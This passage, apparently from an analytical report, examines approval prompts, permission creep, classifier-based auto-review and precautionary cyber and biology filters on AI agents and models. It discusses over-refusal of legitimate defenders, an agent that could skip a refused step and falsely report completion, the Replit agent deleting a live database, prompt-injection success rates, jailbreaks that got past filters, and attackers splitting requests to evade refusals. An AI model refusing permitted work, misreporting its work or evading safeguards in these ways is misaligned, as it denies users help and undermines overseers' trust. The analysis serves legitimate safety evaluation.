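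These agents also have narrow jobs. An airline's agent has a fixed set of tools, and its developer can list most of the rules in advance. Hong and colleagues found no benchmark for general-purpose agents with verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, so their results provide little evidence about a coding agent with a shell.

Blocking can even count as success in the airline test, because some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that grants the request fails the task. After reading the transcripts, Hong and colleagues suggest that the gains also came from the message sent with each block. It explained which rule the agent had broken, so the agent could correct its mistake and continue. Explanations helped VeriGuard's agents in the same way.

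The contrast with the Cedar study is smaller than it appears, because Hong and colleagues wrote medical guardrails for only 23 of the 88 rules. They left out some rules that no simple check could enforce and ten that required medical knowledge they didn't have, such as the right units for each drug. The Cedar policy covered more of the rules and would have intervened in 85 of the 86 runs containing a write that had already passed the 23 guardrails. A live test of the broader policy would show whether agents could satisfy it after a block or would lose the tasks.

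Extending the guardrails to the remaining rules could make agents fail more tasks. Across the three benchmarks, Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 74% of the rules that applied to the agent. Many of the others depend on interpretation. One prohibits the airline's agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. The researchers note that a developer could enforce this in code by blocking compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". This would prevent mistaken payouts, but it would also deny compensation to a customer who wrote "I'd like my money back for the hotel".

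## Whether people can handle the approvals that restriction creates

Many systems let a person lift a block through an approval prompt. The prompt gives no protection if the person approves everything. Measures such as HITL load count how many approvals a policy requires, but they don't show whether the person would notice a harmful action among the harmless ones.

### Why people stop reading

Approval fatigue sets in because almost every command that needs approval is harmless. A developer who has just allowed forty harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. The prompts look alike, approving takes one click, and refusing delays work the developer asked for. Reading each prompt carefully takes longer and hardly ever changes the decision, so clicking "allow" becomes a habit.

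Suppose one approval prompt in 2,000 concerns a harmful action, and a developer needs 20 seconds to read each prompt properly. The developer would spend about 11 hours reading for every harmful action that appeared. At 50 prompts a day, harmful actions would appear an average of 40 working days apart. The reading may still be worthwhile if the action would destroy a company's records, but the developer would see no benefit from it for about two months.

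Approval prompts often give people little information they can use. Wang and colleagues found that some products give no context when they ask whether to allow an action, while others show the raw command, which most non-programmers can't judge. The most informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, tend to appear with less common kinds of approval. A single request to reorganise a program's login code could trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code.

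### Permissions that only grow

Approval prompts are common in commercial agents. Of the 21 production systems that Wang and colleagues examined as of April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. Sixteen let someone configure which files, tools and networks the agent could reach, and 14 let someone write rules for it. Many did all three.

Wang and colleagues take these figures as evidence that human judgement is a more reliable basis for security than current automated checks, but the figures show only what companies chose to ship. A company might rely on approval prompts because they are easy to build or because they make the user responsible for the outcome. The researchers also describe human participation in its current form as "broken".

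One problem is permission creep, in which an agent's permissions gradually widen as the user keeps clicking "always allow". Few products show the user how far this has gone. Wang and colleagues name only two systems that support narrowing permissions again: OpenClaw and the administrator policy in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They add in an appendix that Claude Code users can narrow permissions by editing their settings. They say users rarely do so, but they base this on public documents, not on records of what users did.

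The deletion of SaaStr's database by Replit's agent, which they cite, is a poor example of this creep because Replit's design already gave the agent access to the live records, without any series of careless approvals.

Usage data from Anthropic provides better evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Anthropic says 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives an agent nearly the same freedom. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules.

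Anthropic also found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For these users, the restrictive default had largely disappeared, although nobody had decided that the agent's actions were safe. Auto mode partly reverses this by ignoring the broadest allow rules while it is on, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

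### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic has said elsewhere that this figure comes from usage data that the product sends back. By August 2026 the company was reporting 97%.

These figures don't prove that people approve carelessly. If 97% of the proposed actions are harmless, a user who reads every prompt will also approve 97% of them. To measure carelessness, we would need to know how many of the approved actions the user would have refused after reading them properly.

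Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users are therefore willing to push back, but a developer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as that it would produce clumsy software. The gap is consistent with approval fatigue, but it could also arise because plans contain more to disagree with.

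### Testing people with a harmful action

A better test is to show people an action they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. Anthropic also ran auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

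The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked it in 937 cases, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything that the classifier allowed, they would have caught only six more dangerous commands. Both missed the other 110.

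Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, refusing about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely cause, though some of the drop may occur because people who approve without reading get through more prompts, and so make up more of the testers who reach that point. Most testers missed the command even early in a session, before they had much time to get tired.

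Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in showing that auto mode outperformed people. The testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command couldn't harm anything they cared about. Developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would probably be harder to spot.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

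One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an LLM referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Who decided | Participants | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
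| The user, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| An LLM, with referrals to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This left most decisions until later, and participants then approved 133 of the 199 cases of overreach they saw. After correction for multiple comparisons, the third group's difference from the first was statistically significant, but its difference from the second wasn't. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among participants from the original recruitment.

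Fatigue can't explain much of this, because nobody saw more than 18 prompts and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Some participants apparently changed their minds when an action seemed useful. Before the simulation, participants in the third group had said the assistant should never take certain actions. When 56 of those actions later appeared as prompts, they approved 24. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

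Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake, either. In the first group, 88% allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call the user hadn't requested but many people would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

Yan's first group therefore did far better than Anthropic's testers. This fits the theory of approval fatigue, because seven of Yan's 18 prompts were candidates for refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. But the studies also differed in other ways. Yan's participants only had to supervise and read plain descriptions, such as one of a $25 lounge pass, while the testers were busy with a coding task and had to interpret commands. In real work, harmful actions may be rarer than in either study.

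### Letting a model review the actions

If people miss most dangerous commands, a developer can have a model review actions first. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions, including shell commands, unless a narrow rule the user has written already allows them. The mode allows edits inside the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, without this review.

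The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that the agent's tools return. Instructions planted in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and neither can the agent's arguments for its own action.

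Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

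The second step removes most of the false positives but adds false negatives. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from cases that an employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. This is again the problem of unclear requirements, and Anthropic hasn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes it without unacceptable drawbacks. Yan also cites a stress test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed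 some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

Anthropic says auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of critical infrastructure. A developer who reads every command might do better than the classifier. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people keep this up for long, but it didn't test experts reviewing a handful of important changes.

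Records of real use also favour the classifier, though less conclusively. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

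Codex has a similar option called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review cut the attack success rate by about 70%, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Claude Code ran without permission checks, so almost all of Claude's advantage came from the models rather than auto mode. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which could change its result.

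### Predicting what the user would say

Another way to reduce prompts is to predict the user's answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether an assistant should share particular data with particular tools. Participants could agree or refuse, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time.

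The system, which Wang and colleagues call AutoPermissions, gives an LLM the user's earlier answers, along with details such as age group and attitude to privacy. A second model predicts the user's next choice from the choices of people who gave similar answers, and the LLM receives this prediction as a recommendation. For example, if those people usually refuse to give a tax tool their social security number, the recommendation is to refuse.

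The combined AutoPermissions system predicted 85.1% of answers correctly. Of the 7,563 test answers, 5,244 granted permission, so always predicting permission would have been correct 69.3% of the time. AutoPermissions still predicted permission for 15.2% of the requests that users refused. For users with no earlier answers, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below that 69.3% baseline.

The test was also easier than everyday use in one respect. Wu and colleagues kept only the permanent answers and dropped those where the participant wanted to be asked again. The dropped answers were more than half of the total and probably included many of the harder decisions. Yan's participants were similarly reluctant to commit themselves and preferred "ask" rules.

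A program's accuracy on ordinary decisions is weak evidence of how it handles rare harmful ones. Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 data requests would send the data to a thief. A program that approves every request is 99.9% accurate but stops none of the thefts. A program that is 85.1% accurate might stop all ten or none, because ten requests barely affect the total. To find out, researchers would have to test it on harmful requests, preferably ones an attacker had designed to look routine.

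Even a perfect prediction of a user's decisions could be unsafe, because it would reproduce the user's mistakes. Wu and colleagues included some unnecessary data in their questions and warned participants that the assistant might ask for too much. Participants still agreed to share the unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed, and about 38% of the time when they correctly judged that it wasn't.

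Wu and colleagues therefore suggest automating only the system's most confident predictions. These were 94.4% accurate but covered just 25.9% of the requests, so the user would still have to decide the other three-quarters.

### The case for fewer, better prompts

Wang and colleagues reply that the failures of current prompts are a reason to improve the prompts rather than remove people from the decision. They propose that systems ask only about risky actions, explain the risk, and warn users when their accumulated approvals have substantially widened an agent's permissions.

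Developers can reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic says sandboxing Claude Code cut them by 84% in internal use, because the agent could work freely inside set boundaries. Someone who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight. The 84% figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The boundaries can also fail. Anthropic says it has put more engineering effort into containment than into supervising agents, and that many of its most surprising security failures were in containment.

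There is less evidence that people make better decisions when they see fewer prompts. In Yan's second group, the LLM removed eight harmless prompts and left ten, seven of which were overreach. Participants approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that filtering helped. Yan's sessions were short, so there may have been little fatigue to relieve. But in Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so preventing fatigue would probably not have been enough unless the prompts also became easier to understand.

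Browser certificate warnings, which Herley also discussed, are the main historical precedent. Most users ignored the early ones. Wang and colleagues say researchers then simplified the language, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice automatic, and that these changes made people much more likely to heed the warnings. They cite *Improving SSL Warnings*, a 2015 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, but don't say how large the improvement was.

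This precedent supports changing the default as much as it supports better wording, because two of the three changes reduced how often users had to decide. Browsers also have an easier task than agents. A certificate warning always concerns the same kind of problem, and the user can often go to another site. An agent's prompt may concern anything from a file to a bank payment, and refusing it can stop the user's own work.

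The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that asking people about a whole plan might make better use of their attention than asking about each step. But the agent may later read a planted instruction and depart from the plan, and the approval protects the user in that case only if software keeps the agent within what the user approved.

For actions that can be undone, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The system could also learn narrow rules from repeated answers. If a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, the system could offer to stop asking about messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. Such rules would reduce prompts without letting the agent run arbitrary programs, which many Claude Code users' rules allow.

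For some actions, blocking outright works better than asking the user for approval. In Yan's simulation, no task required access to private information, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked both attempts to read it without interfering with any task. Only ten of the 35 participants chose that rule, while 23 chose "ask". They didn't know which requests were coming, so it was reasonable to put off the decision. But when the assistant asked those 23 people whether it could read their private messages, 17 said yes.

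## Precautionary filters on cyber and biology requests, and the legitimate users they block

A person supervising an agent can usually lift a block by approving the action. When a filter on a hosted model blocks a question, the user usually can't override it, because the filter exists partly to restrain users. These filters also burden different people from the ones they protect. Security staff, biologists and students lose answers they wanted for legitimate reasons, while the people protected from an attack may never know that a filter stopped it.

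### Restricting a model before tests settle what it can do

OpenAI assigns its most capable models risk levels, including "High" and "Critical", and higher levels call for stronger safeguards. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it classified the model as Critical the following month. Anthropic similarly released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against misuse and theft, before establishing that the model needed them.

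These decisions apply a restrictive default to a model's abilities. Anthropic said it might relax the Opus 4 safeguards if further testing showed that the model fell short of the threshold. Such evidence gets harder to produce as models improve. A developer can be fairly confident that a model won't help a skilled attacker if it can't write even a simple exploit, but once it can, the developer has to estimate how much difference that would make in a real attack.

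Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It says it will block the model's use for penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems with permission, until it has better ways of limiting access to "known good actors". It also aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. This restriction should loosen as those models improve, even if Fable 5 stays the same.

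Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Tricking a model into finding the flaw would have been valuable to an attacker then, but today it would score zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

### How a filter's threshold trades one error for the other

A request filter uses a classifier to score how likely a conversation is to involve something harmful, and it blocks any conversation that scores above a threshold the developer sets. If a question about how a piece of malware survives a restart scores 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 lets it through and a threshold of 0.2 blocks it. The lower threshold stops more attackers who disguise their requests, but also more analysts trying to remove malware.

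Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably benign requests that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that get past its safeguards. A minor jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin, which were unlikely to do harm.

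As with checks on an agent's actions, these filters have low precision because harmful requests are rare. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct.

Suppose the developer lowers the threshold, and the filter catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests but also blocks 3% of the legitimate ones, or about 30,000. For each of the four additional harmful requests it catches, it blocks about 6,250 more legitimate ones. The lower threshold could still be a good choice if one of those four requests would have helped someone make a biological weapon, but a terrible one if all four would have produced clumsy phishing emails.

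The errors also fall unevenly, which the average doesn't show. If 10,000 of the million requests concern security work, and half of the original 5,000 wrong blocks fall on them, the filter wrongly blocks a quarter of security staff's requests and about one in 400 of everyone else's.

The figures Anthropic has given for its newest models are hard to use in this calculation. The most recent information is in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page that also covers Opus 5.5. As of September 2026, false-positive rates were lowest for three of Anthropic's filters: biology, the development of advanced LLMs, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor. Cybersecurity must therefore have a higher rate, but the page gives no numbers. In the three categories with the lowest rates, Anthropic charges for a request even if the filter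 blocks it before the model answers. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but legitimate users also pay when a filter blocks their requests by mistake.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its tests. This is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how many legitimate requests the filter still blocked.

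When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic said its filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. SecurityBrief UK quotes a practitioner who mistook this for the false-positive rate, but a trigger rate also counts correct blocks, and a session can contain many requests. If attackers are as rare as in the example, though, nearly all the flagged sessions belonged to legitimate users, so the mistake barely changes the average. More importantly, the practitioner said that terms central to routine defensive work, such as CVEs (the standard reference numbers for known software flaws), triggered the filter far more often in the firm's own tests.

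Outside testers also found that blocking varied widely by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 on a broad set of tasks and triggered the filters on about 8% of them, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Benchmark questions may be more direct than ordinary requests, but an overall rate below 5% is a poor guide to how often a biologist would be blocked.

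### Student defenders and 291 refusals

The best data on refused defenders come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students protect live computer systems while professionals attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges between the students and three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers work at Scale AI, which tests models and supplies training data for them. They treated every request as legitimate because the competition permitted it.

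The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models most often refused requests for system hardening, or fixing weaknesses in a computer's settings, at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis (34.3%), vulnerability assessment (22.7%) and incident response (18.9%). They refused no requests for log analysis, which seldom involves attack terms.

| Wording of the request | Share refused |
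|---|---|
| Includes attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| No attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| Claims authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| No claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| Includes both | 50.0% |

The models therefore refused requests with attack vocabulary 2.72 times as often. But a program given only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance. One given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning did much better. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning, rather than simply reacting to particular words, which makes the problem harder to fix than a list of banned words would be.

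The paper calls the requests with and without attack vocabulary "semantically equivalent", but its comparison doesn't show that they are. Someone who types "exploit" may be asking for something riskier than someone who doesn't. The percentages also imply that only about one request in twenty contained such a word, so the 30.5% figure is based on roughly 120 requests.

Claiming authorisation seemed to make models more likely to refuse. They may have learned that attackers often make the same claim. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused requests without the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, some of those requests might have succeeded on a second attempt without any rewriting, because models don't always give the same answer twice.

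One of the rewritten requests also shows how broadly the study defines legitimate work. A student wanted a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors for a contest. The program is reasonable for that purpose, but it is an attack tool, and a model cannot determine which networks the student will run it on.

The refusal counts are probably too high. Software labelled the answers by looking for phrases such as "I can't help", and it also counted vague answers and warnings as refusals. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell's (2026) summary of the study, overstates what the software measured by calling the 12.2% "outright" refusals. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had labelled 50% as refusals. Both rates are far above 12.2%, so the 200 answers can't have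 been typical of the full set, and the overall figure can't be corrected simply by scaling it down.

The models date from 2024. The study examined single exchanges, so it couldn't measure how often students got help after rewording a question. Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to matter more for agents. A student can reword a refused question or do the job by hand, but an agent cleaning up after a break-in might skip the refused step and report that it had finished, leaving the system exposed.

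### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's Mythos-class models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 the company released the first of them only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9 it launched two versions of a newer model: Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for the Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and model distillation, for the public.

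Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers any request to Fable 5 that a filter flags, and the user sees a notice. A user whose request is flagged by mistake therefore usually still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. The difference may be negligible for a simple question, but it may be as bad as a refusal for a long investigation that only the stronger model can finish.

Complaints began within a day. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, the security specialist Matt Suiche said that just asking for secure code could send a user to the older model. Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* reports a biologist's claim that Fable 5 switched models when she greeted it. Anthropic says the filters on its later Opus models check everything the model reads, including its memory of the user, web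 results and files. If Fable 5's filters worked the same way, a stored profile identifying her as a biologist could have triggered the switch, even though a greeting contains no biology.

Anthropic had expected such complaints, and says it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the filter. On this view, the filtered launch should be compared with a delayed release rather than with an unfiltered Fable 5. The argument is stronger for programmers and accountants, who got a better model sooner, than for biologists, who would have waited for a usable version either way.

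The developers worry that useful and dangerous work in biology can be nearly identical. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic says its tests show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor help unavailable anywhere else, and that misuse could be catastrophic. If that is right, the premise that some harms are permanent applies more strongly here than to deleted files or leaked code.

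Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, and that it reversed the policy after a backlash. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that users can probe a visible filter for weaknesses, so it has to be made robust, which takes time. A hidden filter, it said, can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic conceded that hiding the restriction was "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden filter may well block fewer people, but those it blocks by mistake can't report the error, because they see only a model that seems worse than it should be.

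On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

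By Anthropic's own account, the tighter filter mainly denied Fable 5's users something that attackers could get from other models. The direct gain in security was therefore small, and programmers had legitimate requests blocked. Still, the change may have been necessary to bring the model back, and it may have made more serious jailbreaks harder to find.

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity filter should and shouldn't block:

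| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging a water supply | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
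| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Suiche's request for secure code belongs in the last row, so a better classifier could fix the problem. A penetration tester's request belongs in the second row, where a better classifier would block it more reliably. Anthropic accepts that such activities are part of professionals' daily work, and says that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the first row. The policy itself therefore blocks many legitimate users, and only a different policy or proof of who they are will help them.

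Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Anthropic says this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Opus 5.5, a later model, has similar biology restrictions.

### A filter in the middle of an incident

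In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models. Its requests contained large volumes of the real commands, attack code and other traces the agents had left, and the providers' filters blocked them. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

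Fortune (2026) identifies the first provider only as a leading US company, so readers can't compare the refusals with that provider's stated policy. The standards Anthropic published that summer classify log analysis and incident response as benign. The students' models refused no requests for log analysis, but students may seldom have pasted in logs of a whole attack. A filter that flags text resembling an attack is especially likely to block such logs wrongly.

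Bianco (2026) calls this friction the "safety penalty" in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group, Talos. He argues that each refusal sends an analyst back to manual work when time matters most, while attackers choose models that don't refuse. He recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse, and either keep another model ready or use one that doesn't refuse at all.

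Talos sells incident response services, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they are unprepared. The advice is still sensible and easy to test. Before its next incident, a security team could submit the logs from an old one to its usual model and count the refusals.

Bianco says the switch delayed Hugging Face's response, though Hugging Face stresses that its AI-assisted analysis still took hours instead of days. Hugging Face also found that running the model itself kept the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys mentioned in it, on the company's systems. That would be a reason to use a local model even if commercial ones never refused. But as Bianco points out, hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, and most companies couldn't make the same change at short notice.

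The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes Hugging Face's complaint that the attacker had no usage policy to obey while filters blocked the company's own investigation. The complaint was accurate, but OpenAI's agents were running with some safeguards off. The incident is good evidence that filters can obstruct defenders, but it is not evidence about whether they restrain criminals using the public versions of the same models.

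Attackers might also exploit the filters. If a filter checks every file a model reads, an intruder could leave text in a company's logs that is likely to trigger it, so that the company's model refuses or a weaker one takes over. None of these accounts describes such an attack, but it would work the same way as crashing a checker that fails closed.

### Do the filters stop anyone?

Developers have two kinds of evidence that filters work, and the first comes from tests. Anthropic says Fable 5's filters prevented any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks, although nobody in that evaluation tried to evade the filters. In another test, an outside partner sent harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. In more than 1,000 hours, a programme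 that paid outsiders for finding weaknesses produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

These results come from the company that sells the model, but some of the testers were independent, and they found weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test before launch, and the government had Amazon's report within three days of release. Anthropic claims only that the filters make serious jailbreaks slow and expensive enough for the company to detect them before anyone uses them widely.

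The second kind of evidence is that attackers have wanted access to commercial models. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, labelled GTG-1002, that had used Claude. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a case in which weak refusals led to real harm. The attackers split the operation into small requests that each looked innocent. They could have used an open-weight model instead, so they presumably thought Claude was worth the extra effort.

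Critics reply that attackers have since gained better alternatives. Bianco says state-sponsored groups moved to models on their own computers after developers banned them from commercial ones, and that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. People can also remove the safety training from an open-weight model. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), a company in Prague reproduced the few cybersecurity abilities of Mythos that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller and cheaper model with more elaborate software around it.

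The objection is strongest when other models are about as good as the restricted one. If Kimi K2.7 can write the same exploit as Fable 5, a filter on Fable 5 delays an attacker by a few minutes. The objection is weaker when no other model can do what the restricted model does. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. The Prague result counts against this, but only for the abilities the company could check. Attackers who need elaborate software to match a commercial model also need skill and time, which many criminals lack.

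Even if open-weight models catch up within a year, a filter gives defenders that time to find and repair flaws first. This benefit depends on defenders having access to the stronger model in the meantime, which is the purpose of Project Glasswing. Blocking defenders outside the programme reduces that benefit.

None of this shows how many attacks the filters have prevented. A developer can count the requests it blocks, but it can't see whether the person gave up, rephrased the request or turned to another model. Similarly, the objection that attackers can switch to alternatives doesn't establish whether most of them do, or whether they succeed as often after switching.

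### Grading requests by their technical content

Users can lie about their purpose, so Linder and colleagues propose ignoring it. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute partly funded the research. In their example, a user supplies the credentials for a cloud account and asks a model to find files whose names contain words such as "password", download them and erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request with one introduction and complied with another, although the requested actions were identical.

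In their framework, experts rate what a request would accomplish on five properties. The table shows these properties and the experts' ratings for two requests. Both are about how to make software start automatically, one when a user logs in to Windows and the other when a Cisco Meraki network device starts up.

| Property | What it measures | Windows | Cisco device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful | Meaningful |
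| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user is an attacker | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer demonstrates | Apprentice | Expert |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer would improve the user's security | Negligible | Negligible |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users would ask | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

Older ways of classifying attacks put the Windows and Cisco requests in the same category, because intruders use automatic start-up to stay in a system. The new ratings separate them. Windows administrators routinely set programs to start automatically, and antivirus software would probably notice an abuse. Fewer legitimate users would need the Cisco instructions, and an intruder on Cisco equipment would be harder to detect.

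A developer then has to turn the ratings into a rule. One of the paper's examples allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. This rule would block both requests, including the ordinary Windows one, because neither improves anyone's security. Irregular says in *Same Request, Different Outcome* that such a strict policy would probably block many useful defensive requests. Other rules in the paper use all five properties and could allow the first request while blocking the second. The framework shows the trade-off, but the developer still has to choose how many legitimate users to turn away.

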